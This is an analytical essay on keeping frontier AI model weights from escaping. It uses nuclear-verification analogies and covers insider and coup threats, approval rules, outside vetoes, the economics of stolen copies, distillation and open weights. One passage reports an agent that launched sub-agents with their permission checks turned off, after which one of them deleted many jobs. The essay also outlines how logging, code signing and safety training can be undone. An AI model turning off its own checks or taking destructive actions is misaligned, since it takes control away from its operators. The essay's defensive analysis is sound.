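Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem of completeness. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already checking the country's declaration of its nuclear material. It now had to judge whether South Africa had kept back enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

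Inspectors couldn't search the whole country, but they could reconstruct what its enrichment plant had produced. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of waste that contains little of it. The plant creates no uranium-235, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.4% uranium-235 and the product is 90%, the plant must have made about 347 kilograms of product. If the government declares only 292 kilograms, 55 kilograms are missing, which is about as much as South Africa used in one bomb.

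The IAEA's inspectors went through years of daily operating records, interviewed former staff and examined the material. The figures did not balance at first, but after further work the agency concluded that the amounts of enriched and depleted uranium were consistent with the amount of natural uranium that had gone in, allowing for the normal uncertainty in such data. It found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. The result depended on good records and on a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed.

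South Africa also told the inspectors that it had destroyed the design documents for its bombs. No material balance could confirm that, because documents can be copied.

### Is there a material balance for a file?

Reconciling a developer's records of chips, electricity and training time in a similar way might reveal that the developer had trained an undeclared model. But training uses the same amount of electricity whether the developer then keeps one copy of the weights or a thousand, so these records can't show how many copies exist.

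The closest equivalent is a meter on a data centre's outgoing cable, which can show that too little data has left to include a useful copy of the weights. It covers only metered exits, and only the period since metering began. It also fails more abruptly than uranium accounting. A shortfall of 55 kilograms of uranium means at most about one hidden bomb, and the government can't make a second from the same metal. But if even one copy of the weights could have left, whoever received it could make any number of others.

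Engineers who design agreements between rival states have proposed a more detailed version of the meter. A simple device on each outgoing cable would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the other state, while the operator kept the traffic itself. The other state could later choose random stretches of traffic for the operator to produce in a secure room on site. Equipment there would check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation that supposedly produced it. Unlike the keeper of an ordinary log, the operator could not choose what was recorded.

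Suppose a data centre sends out a petabyte in a month, including a disguised one-terabyte copy of the weights. The copy is a thousandth of the traffic, so 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of including part of it. The verifier then has to recognise it, which is difficult if the thief has hidden the data in genuine-looking replies.

Monfared and colleagues propose timed puzzles for GPUs that the verifier knows about but doesn't trust. A chip answers late if it is secretly running another model, or if it has to fetch data that is supposed to be in its own memory. The researchers present these delays as indications of use, not proof. Such puzzles might expose a hidden copy running on a declared chip, but not one stored on a disk or running in an undeclared building.

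The best evidence of such hidden copies may come from people. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors spent four years looking for records of Iraq's weapons programmes. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run those programmes, fled to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraqi officials took the inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found more than half a million pages of records.

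## Insiders who control the safeguards

Hussein Kamel's defection alarmed Iraqi officials because he knew what they had hidden. The people who run an AI company can likewise find out about every copy of its weights, and the guards, engineers and auditors who protect those copies work for them. Most weight security is meant to protect a company from thieves and disloyal staff, and it does much less against a chief executive who wants to misuse the model.

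Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this threat in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. Anyone who wanted to seize power used to need help from soldiers, officials and other staff, who could refuse. AI that did their work would remove that obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader, train hidden loyalties into models that other people rely on, or restrict the strongest AI capabilities to a small group. The paper warns about heads of state as well as heads of AI companies.

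They recommend strong security for weights, to stop insiders from building secret loyalties into a model or using versions without its guardrails. They also want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, which doesn't require handing over the weights.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop insiders from changing a model's weights to give it a secret loyalty, or stop a leader from using a version without safeguards, because both can be done on the company's own machines. A leader would want a copy elsewhere mainly in case they were dismissed or the machines were switched off.

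Some readers replied that leaders could abuse the remedies too. A politician who feared that a rival would seize power through AI might install allies to supervise the laboratories and call this a safeguard. So it matters who appoints the people who run the safeguards.

### What undoes each safeguard

Each safeguard for weights depends on a setting, a key or an approval, and whoever controls that can undo the safeguard. Companies publish little about who has this control, so the third column lists who usually has it.

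| Safeguard | Lever that undoes it | Who usually holds the lever | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound data limit | Raising the limit, or approving another way out | The developer's network engineers, or the cloud company's | Whoever sets the limiter and guards the exits |
| Enclave that runs only approved code | Signing a program that leaks the weights | The developer's release engineers, and the chip maker for firmware | The code's reviewers and the holders of the signing keys |
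| Sealed weights | Changing the key service's rule about which machines get the key | Administrators at the developer or the cloud company | Those administrators, and the chip maker that vouches for the machines |
| Key split so that any *k* of *n* shares open it | Bringing *k* shares together | Often staff of one company, if anyone has split the key | At least *n* − *k* + 1 of the shareholders |
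| Audit log | Switching it off, or using a tool that writes no entries | Security staff at the developer or the cloud company | Whoever runs the logging, and an outsider who keeps a recent hash |

If a company owns its data centres, everyone in the third column except the chip maker ultimately reports to the chief executive. Five safeguards can then amount to one, because the same person can give the orders for all five.

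Code-signing authority, the power to approve which software may run where the weights are readable, is probably the most dangerous control an insider can hold. Its holder can approve a program that copies the weights or stops writing log entries. Attestation won't reveal the problem, because the program is approved. The outbound cap would still slow the transfer of the copy, but under the SL5 draft large transfers leave on encrypted drives, so anyone who can approve both a program and a drive can get around the cap.

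### Two-person rules

Under dual approval, a system carries out a sensitive command, such as copying weights to a new site, only after two authorised people agree. Under two-person presence, nobody may be alone in a room where they could access the weights. Anthropic compared such rules to a vault that opens only with two people's keys in an early statement supporting them.

Both rules work well against a lone defector. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the NSA, copied a huge number of secret documents on his own. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for administrators. If two named approvers each have a 2% chance of defecting in a given year, the figure used earlier, and act independently, the chance that both defect in the same year is 0.04%.

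A two-person rule works only if the second person pays attention. According to a 2014 NSA memo, a colleague typed his password into Snowden's computer without knowing that Snowden would capture it. An engineer who approves forty routine requests a day may likewise give the next one little thought.

Two-person rules are much weaker when both people answer to the same boss. Software at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX closed the positions of customers whose losses exceeded their deposits, but exempted founder Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. His co-founder Gary Wang testified in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had told him and the head of engineering, Nishad Singh, to write special privileges for the firm into the code. A rule requiring two senior engineers to approve each change would not have stopped this, because Wang and Singh made the change together.

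The rule that two American missile officers must act together to launch has a similar limit. It stops either officer from starting a war alone, but both have orders to obey the president. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and ended his career.

It also matters who chooses the approvers. Suppose a chief executive wants an improper copy of the weights, and each of ten authorised employees would go along with a probability of 30%. If the rules name the two who must approve, the chance that both comply is 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 9%. If any two of the ten will do, the chief can ask around, and the chance of finding two is

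1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> ≈ 85%

A larger pool of approvers is convenient when people are ill or on holiday, but it helps a chief who can choose whom to ask. If software picks the pair at random, the chance for each request is 9% again. Anyone who refuses is also a witness, but that is useful only if they can safely tell someone the chief doesn't control.

### Staff tiers in the SL5 draft

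Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custodians of the weights at level 5. Staff at every level fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long form the US government uses for security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews candidates and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

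The obligations grow with the level. Staff at level 3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at level 4 must give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave, and the company closely monitors what they do on its systems.

Two people must approve sensitive operations on the most capable models and their encryption keys, and for operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a level 5 custodian. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two authorised people must always be present. Everyone else must be accompanied by a custodian the whole time, and the company logs what they do. Read literally, the escort rule applies to a chief executive without level 5 clearance.

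The draft is less strict about who enforces these measures. It adapts a US government standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager responsible for certifying the rooms. A chief executive who can dismiss that officer has a good deal of influence over whether the rooms are certified.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is good enough, since a company can use only the sources that the law opens to private employers. Their draft lists as an open question whether SL5 needs government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They are concerned with spies, and better vetting would help less against a founder, who may have no debts or foreign handlers and may sincerely believe that taking control is for the best.

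### What developers publish

In 2024 OpenAI said that access to storage holding sensitive research weights required approval from several parties. The protections Anthropic announced in May 2025 included two-party authorisation for access to weights. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still listed this among ten notable controls, along with caps on outbound data and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Hiding weak points makes sense for security, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how independent the two approvers are.

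Anthropic's report says these protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use newly discovered flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. The SL5 Task Force similarly says, on the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* page, that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

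Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats leaders as a possible threat. Its recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Developers should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

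On its own, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. This would make it harder for insiders to conspire unnoticed. But the company would own the logs, and a privileged insider might train a hidden loyalty into the weights of the AI that reads them.

An incident in the August report shows that gaps in logging can arise without any conspiracy. Anthropic did not log the AI use of one employee, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this, and ai.rud.is notes that monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters.

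In the other incident, a setting turned off the filters against biological misuse for outside contractors and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. This lasted for about eleven months and 133 million exchanges. A later review found no evidence of worrying misuse. Neither incident involved stolen weights, but an insider who wanted to copy weights undetected would look for this kind of setting.

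The same policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the unredacted assessment. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and they must be able to send reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. The policy doesn't guarantee that option for reports about the chief executive, though the board gets a quarterly update on all reports.

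A board's formal power over a chief executive can also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If the board had wanted to block access to the model weights, it would have needed those same employees to cooperate.

In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) lists the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A copy may not count as such an incident if the person who orders it is also the one who authorises it.

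### Moving a lever outside the company

An outside party can block a chief executive who controls everyone inside the company. The main candidates are the cloud provider that runs the machines, the chipmaker and a government regulator, and each could refuse something different.

A cloud company could refuse to raise the outbound cap, connect another cable or let someone leave with a drive, and it could cut the power. For these checks, it needs to see how much data leaves and who enters the building, but not what users ask the model. Its network engineers and technicians would also become insiders. To guard against attacks like TEE.fail, the cloud company should not also control the operating system.

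A cloud company's independence from the developers it serves is doubtful. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, and Google trains competing models. A cloud company therefore has a commercial reason to agree to what a large customer wants, and sometimes a reason to obstruct a rival. If a developer has its own data centres, no cloud company is in a position to refuse its requests.

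A chip maker could refuse to sign new firmware or withdraw its certificate for a particular chip. A developer that controls the key service could ignore the withdrawal, so the chip maker's veto would be much stronger if each chip needed a new licence every day. To issue licences, the chip maker would have to identify each chip, and perhaps have a hash of the software it was running, but would not need the weights. The few chip maker employees who can sign firmware for every chip of that type would become the new insiders.

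Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI gives some idea of how strong such a veto is. A federal magistrate ordered Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone by writing and signing software that removed the limit on passcode guesses. Apple was able to refuse because the FBI did not have its signing key and could not sign the software itself. But after about six weeks the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case.

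A regulator could hold a share of the decryption key, or its signature could be required on new software. Before signing, it would have to read the source code and compile it independently. If a developer changes the software around the weights 20 times a day and each change takes two reviewers half a day, the regulator needs 20 full-time reviewers for that one company. They must all be able to understand code that a hostile insider may have written to mislead them. The reviewers would also be insiders themselves, because they would know in detail how the weights are protected.

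Existing regulatory proposals mostly stop short of this. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest option it describes is a new institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect sites, try to break in, protect whistleblowers and suspend operations. In milder versions, the government would withdraw permission to sell to federal agencies, or an industry body would withdraw a certificate.

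A suspension order works only if people obey it, whereas withholding a key share would physically prevent the model from being started again. But if a leader is misusing a model that is already running, inspections and protected whistleblowers may do more than a key share, because they can reveal the misuse.

### Delay, larger targets and state capture

An outside veto can delay urgent repairs. If engineers find on a Friday night that a flaw is leaking weights, they need to install a repair before a regulator's staff return on Monday. Any sensible scheme would therefore include an emergency procedure, and a leader who can declare an emergency can use it to get around the veto. The automatic emergency transfers of 1956 weakened the AEC's custody in the same way. A narrower exception might let the company stop the model or remove a program without outside approval, but not release a key or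 add new code.

Delay also hinders ordinary work. In the talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, said that American clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign citizens, and that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She also said that some developers still had weights on researchers' laptops. Rules that slow engineers down tempt them to keep such copies, which no approval procedure would cover.

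Outside parties that hold keys are also targets. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. A government review the following year found that Microsoft still did not know how they had got the key. A chip maker's or cloud company's key might protect several developers' weights, so stealing it would be worth more effort than stealing from any one developer. The danger is much smaller if the key works only with the developer's approval than if it opens the weights by itself, because a thief would still need that approval.

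Vetting records need protection as well. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of them from SF-86 forms. The private vetting in the SL5 draft would collect similar details about the few people who can approve access to weights, which could help a spy choose whom to blackmail. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's vetting programmes. This would spare companies some of the work, but the government would then hold more of the records.

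State capture is the hardest of these objections to answer, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern extends to heads of state. In practice, whoever can replace a regulator controls its veto. If a government holds one of two keys and can legally compel the company to use the other, it controls both, and an arrangement meant to check the company has made the government's task easier. Even an official whose only power is to shut a company down can use that power to command it, by demanding favours for not doing so.

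The email provider Lavabit faced such an order in 2013, when American investigators demanded the encryption key that protected all its users so they could watch one account, reportedly Snowden's. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first gave them the key on paper in tiny type. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable version, and he then closed the company. Closing protected his users' later messages, but a developer that had surrendered the key to its model's weights could not protect the weights by shutting down. Someone who held a share of the key in another country might be beyond the order's reach, though few governments would let a foreigner block a model that their own armed forces used.

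## What an escaped copy gives its holder

Even a key-holder in another country can't stop someone who already has a readable copy of the weights from using it. But they still need chips to run it, and a model that was the best in the world in January may be ordinary by autumn.

### What the custodian loses

The custodian permanently loses the power to recall an escaped copy, shut it down, refuse a use of it or enforce its safeguards. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The researchers retrained a closed model through OpenAI's own service, so removing safeguards doesn't require stealing the weights. But OpenAI can monitor or close that service, while it couldn't monitor or stop the retraining of a stolen copy.

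Whether an escaped copy destroys the check depends on who has it. Suppose a developer and a regulator each hold half of a model's key, and a criminal group steals a readable copy. The developer's leaders still can't open their own sealed weights without the regulator, so the check between those two still works. It is less useful, though, if the regulator wanted to keep everyone from using the model's most dangerous abilities. If the leaders have the escaped copy themselves, they can run it without the regulator's half of the key. And if the thief posts the file online, as happened with LLaMA, anyone who can get the chips can run the model without the regulator's consent.

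The custodian keeps its power over later versions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay from August 2026, points out that people who have a model's weights can use the model but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory can. A thief who stole one version may be able to steal the next, but would need another successful theft for each new version.

### How many chips does a thief need?

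Chips offer the best hope that some of the check survives, because they are rivalrous, as the AEC's cores were.

The hardware requirements of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 are public and give an idea of the scale involved. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits each. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes, about 1.5 times the size of the example model. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a program for running models, running one copy takes at least eight NVIDIA B300 chips or sixteen of the older B200s.

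With eight chips working for a single user, the model writes about 111 tokens a second. Chips are far more productive when many users share them, because each time a chip reads the weights from memory it can apply them to many conversations. In bulk service, vLLM's developers got more than 2,000 tokens a second from each chip. If a task needs 20 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads, 10,000 tasks need

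10,000 × 20 ÷ 2,000 = 100 chips

Hyperstack ran the model for $64 an hour on spare capacity. If that price covered eight chips, the costs are roughly these:

| What the holder wants | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for one user | 8 | $64 |
| 10,000 tasks at once, sharing copies | 100 | $800 |
| 10,000 separate copies | 80,000 | $640,000 |

Running 10,000 separate copies for a year would take 80,000 chips and cost about $5.6 billion, if anyone would rent out that many. Only a state or a very large company could do it. But hardly anyone needs separate copies, and needing only 100 chips instead greatly weakens the argument that a lack of hardware will limit what a thief can do.

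The figure of 100 chips is optimistic, because vLLM's developers measured their bulk speed on closely linked racks, and long tasks take up memory that would otherwise serve other users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Even if real work took 1,000 chips, ten times the estimate, they would cost $8,000 an hour. A thief can also shrink the model. By August 2026 a group called QuantTrio had published *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a version whose name implies a file of about 875 gigabytes, which would fit on four B300s.

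Chip owners can stop an escaped copy from running on a vast scale more easily than they can stop it from running at all, because a customer who wants 80,000 chips has to negotiate for them, while one who rents a hundred looks like any other start-up.

### How fast a stolen model ages

An escaped copy stays as capable as it was on the day it escaped, while other models improve. The holder's advantage ends when anyone can download an equally capable model.

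Estimates of how long that takes differ. The research organisation Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking ability in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The longer figure is probably more accurate for a thief who wants to do real work, since developers can train a model on the public questions or similar ones.

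Someone who steals a model on the day of its release is therefore four to ten months ahead of people who download open-weight models. If the developer used the model internally for three months before release and the thief took it at the start of that period, the lead is seven to thirteen months.

Astral Codex Ten treats a similar gap, of about six months, as warning time. Dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, which gives governments and the models' developers time to prepare before open models have them. If a new model is stolen, they lose that time.

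As an escaped model ages, some of its dangers shrink more than others. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Such attacks stop working once users have the update, and an old model then has to find flaws in software that newer models have already checked. Age reduces the biological danger less, because people can't install an update against a new virus. A model that could help someone make one in 2026 could still do so in 2030.

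The cost of a given ability also falls fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes a Stanford estimate that matching GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, became more than 280 times cheaper in about two years. It also quotes Epoch AI's finding that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, and about 40-fold for moderately difficult tests. Most of the drop comes from better and smaller models, so it doesn't help the holder of an old copy. Hardware alone became about 30% cheaper a year.

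If those trends continued, a stolen model that costs $64 an hour to run would cost about $45 an hour after a year, because hardware would be cheaper. A newer model with the same ability would cost about $7 an hour at the slowest rate of decline and $1.60 at the middle rate, so the thief would do better to download the newer model. The trend would also hurt chip owners, because an ability that takes a hundred chips this year may soon take only a few.

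### Who gains most from a copy?

A lone defector, such as an engineer who leaves with a drive, can rent eight chips for about $46,000 a month, which is expensive for one person but affordable for a few weeks. The defector then has a model without safeguards or logs, some months before the public can get one as capable. A custodian should worry about crimes that a single copy could help with, since the defector could not afford to run 10,000. The defector could do more harm by publishing the file than by using it.

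Criminal groups have more money, and some charge their computing to victims' accounts. LLMjackers have run up $100,000 a day this way, which would rent about 65 groups of eight chips, enough to run tens of thousands of tasks at once. The copy would help criminals most with fraud and hacking. Their advantage would last until defenders had equally good models, or until the police persuaded a cloud company to cut them off.

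A rival state might run a stolen model on tens of thousands of its own chips, and no cloud company could cut it off. In 2025 China had about 15% of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and the United States had about three-quarters, according to estimates in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Smugglers add to China's capacity. In December 2025 the US Justice Department reported breaking up a network that had moved at least $160 million of restricted NVIDIA chips.

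If a state already has good models, stealing one may save it only a few months. Those months could still matter a great deal if the stolen model does AI research. A state could also keep training the stolen model, which most other thieves could not afford to do.

Company leaders gain the least from an escaped copy. They already have the newest model on their own machines, so they don't have to rely on a copy that becomes outdated, and they can get a version without safeguards without stealing it. In the earlier illustration, a developer used 40,000 chips to serve customers. Based on the figures for Kimi K3, a leader who diverted 1% of those chips could run 40,000 tasks at once, and customers would notice at most a slightly slower service.

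Custody also restrains these leaders least, because the people who guard the weights work for them. An outside party with a real veto, such as a cloud company that controls the building, would change this. A leader would then have reason to want an escaped copy, but would also have to find chips that the cloud company didn't control. Rivalrous chips could thus check leaders more effectively than they check other holders, provided that the leaders don't own the chips.

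### Distillation: taking the ability without the file

A competitor can learn from a model's answers even when the weights are locked up. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the replies, and trains its own model to give those replies a high probability. This is ordinary training on text that another model wrote.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

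The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of targeting Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts, and resellers that removed identifying information from requests. When a developer blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another. In some prompts, they asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because that reasoning is valuable for training and developers often hide it.

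None of the safeguards for weights would have prevented this. A distiller can query a sealed model like any other customer. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't help, since a billion tokens at 17 bits each come to about two gigabytes, or 0.2% of the example model. The accounts needn't look unusual. In June, Anthropic told senators that operators connected to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 44 days, through about 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

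The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's progress in AI, and the six companies did not answer requests for comment. Even if every allegation is true, the number of tokens doesn't show how much of the companies' success came from those tokens.

American officials and companies disagree about how good a distilled model is. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in April that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in their models' reliability, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The wider gap on secret tests partly fits Kratsios's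 view, but a model ten months behind is still very capable.

The agencies suggested that developers quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an honest customer suspected by mistake would get bad answers and never know why.

Distillation works only on a model that the distiller can query, so a developer can protect its most powerful model from distillation by keeping it for internal use. An outsider who wants that model has to steal the weights or learn how the developer made it.

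### Forty-four ways to lose a method

Learning how a developer made a model may be easier than stealing its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, identifies 44 routes for stealing methods, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier list for weights. Methods here are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A useful method can be a few lines of code, so an employee can reveal it in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a screen. Employees also remember methods when they change jobs.

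The participating experts considered spying through people and mistakes by staff highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At their two highest security levels, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on its researchers' travel and communication. They expect these rules to disrupt daily work more than rules for guarding weights do, because a company can keep weights in one place but has to let its researchers talk to each other.

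Stolen methods help a different set of people. Someone who has the weights needs eight chips, while someone who has only the methods must still train a model. But the methods make training cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years' worth of methods would save a factor of

2<sup>24/8</sup> = 8

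so a rival could do with 12,500 chips what had taken 100,000. This is of great value to a state with too few chips and almost none to a lone defector. The two kinds of theft also overlap, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

### Spreading copies on purpose

If copies are hard to contain, another way to prevent a monopoly is to give everyone a copy. The release of Kimi K3 made this a political dispute in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models.

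On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, defended open models in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI.

In the part of the letter about power, the signatories argue that a few closed models are "single points of failure" and leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Customers who have the weights can run a model wherever they like without being locked in to a supplier. The signatories also expect openness to improve security, because more people can look for flaws and defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

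Amodei replied three days later in a statement published by Anthropic, which had not signed. He denied wanting a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He instead proposed keeping powerful chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He most feared an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and pointed out that such a government might never release its model.

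He disputed the signatories' claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a serious problem for the letter's case, because nobody can withdraw the weights if the signatories are wrong. A public release also gives every user the power to act alone. If a million people had a model that could help cause a pandemic, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 10%.

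A download also does little against a monopoly of power if a few companies and countries still own most of the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer GPUs. A university with eight chips and a company with 40,000 can run the same open model, but the company can do thousands of times as much with it. Several of the signatories sell or rent out chips. Still, open models reduce a supplier's power, since it can't cut off a hospital or ministry that has its own copy and the machines to run it.

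Amodei's proposals would slow China and catch dangerous models before release, but a leader could misuse a model inside the company without releasing it. Restricting chips and distillation would also protect the lead of the few American companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Anthropic recognises malicious leaders as a threat in its safety policy, but the two dangers Amodei listed in this reply were authoritarian governments and the misuse or misalignment of powerful models in general.

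Amodei's support for harmless open models may also mean little in practice. Astral Codex Ten observes that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and the Firefox attacks came two months later. If the tests were strict, the best open models would probably fail them. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks dismissed the approach as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

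In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). The United States restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in civilian government contracts. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

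Moonshot tried a compromise with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by cutting data on hacking before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This may stop a lone criminal, because restoring a missing skill should take more data and computation than removing a refusal. A well-funded group could train the skill back in, and meanwhile, defenders who rely on the open model lack it.
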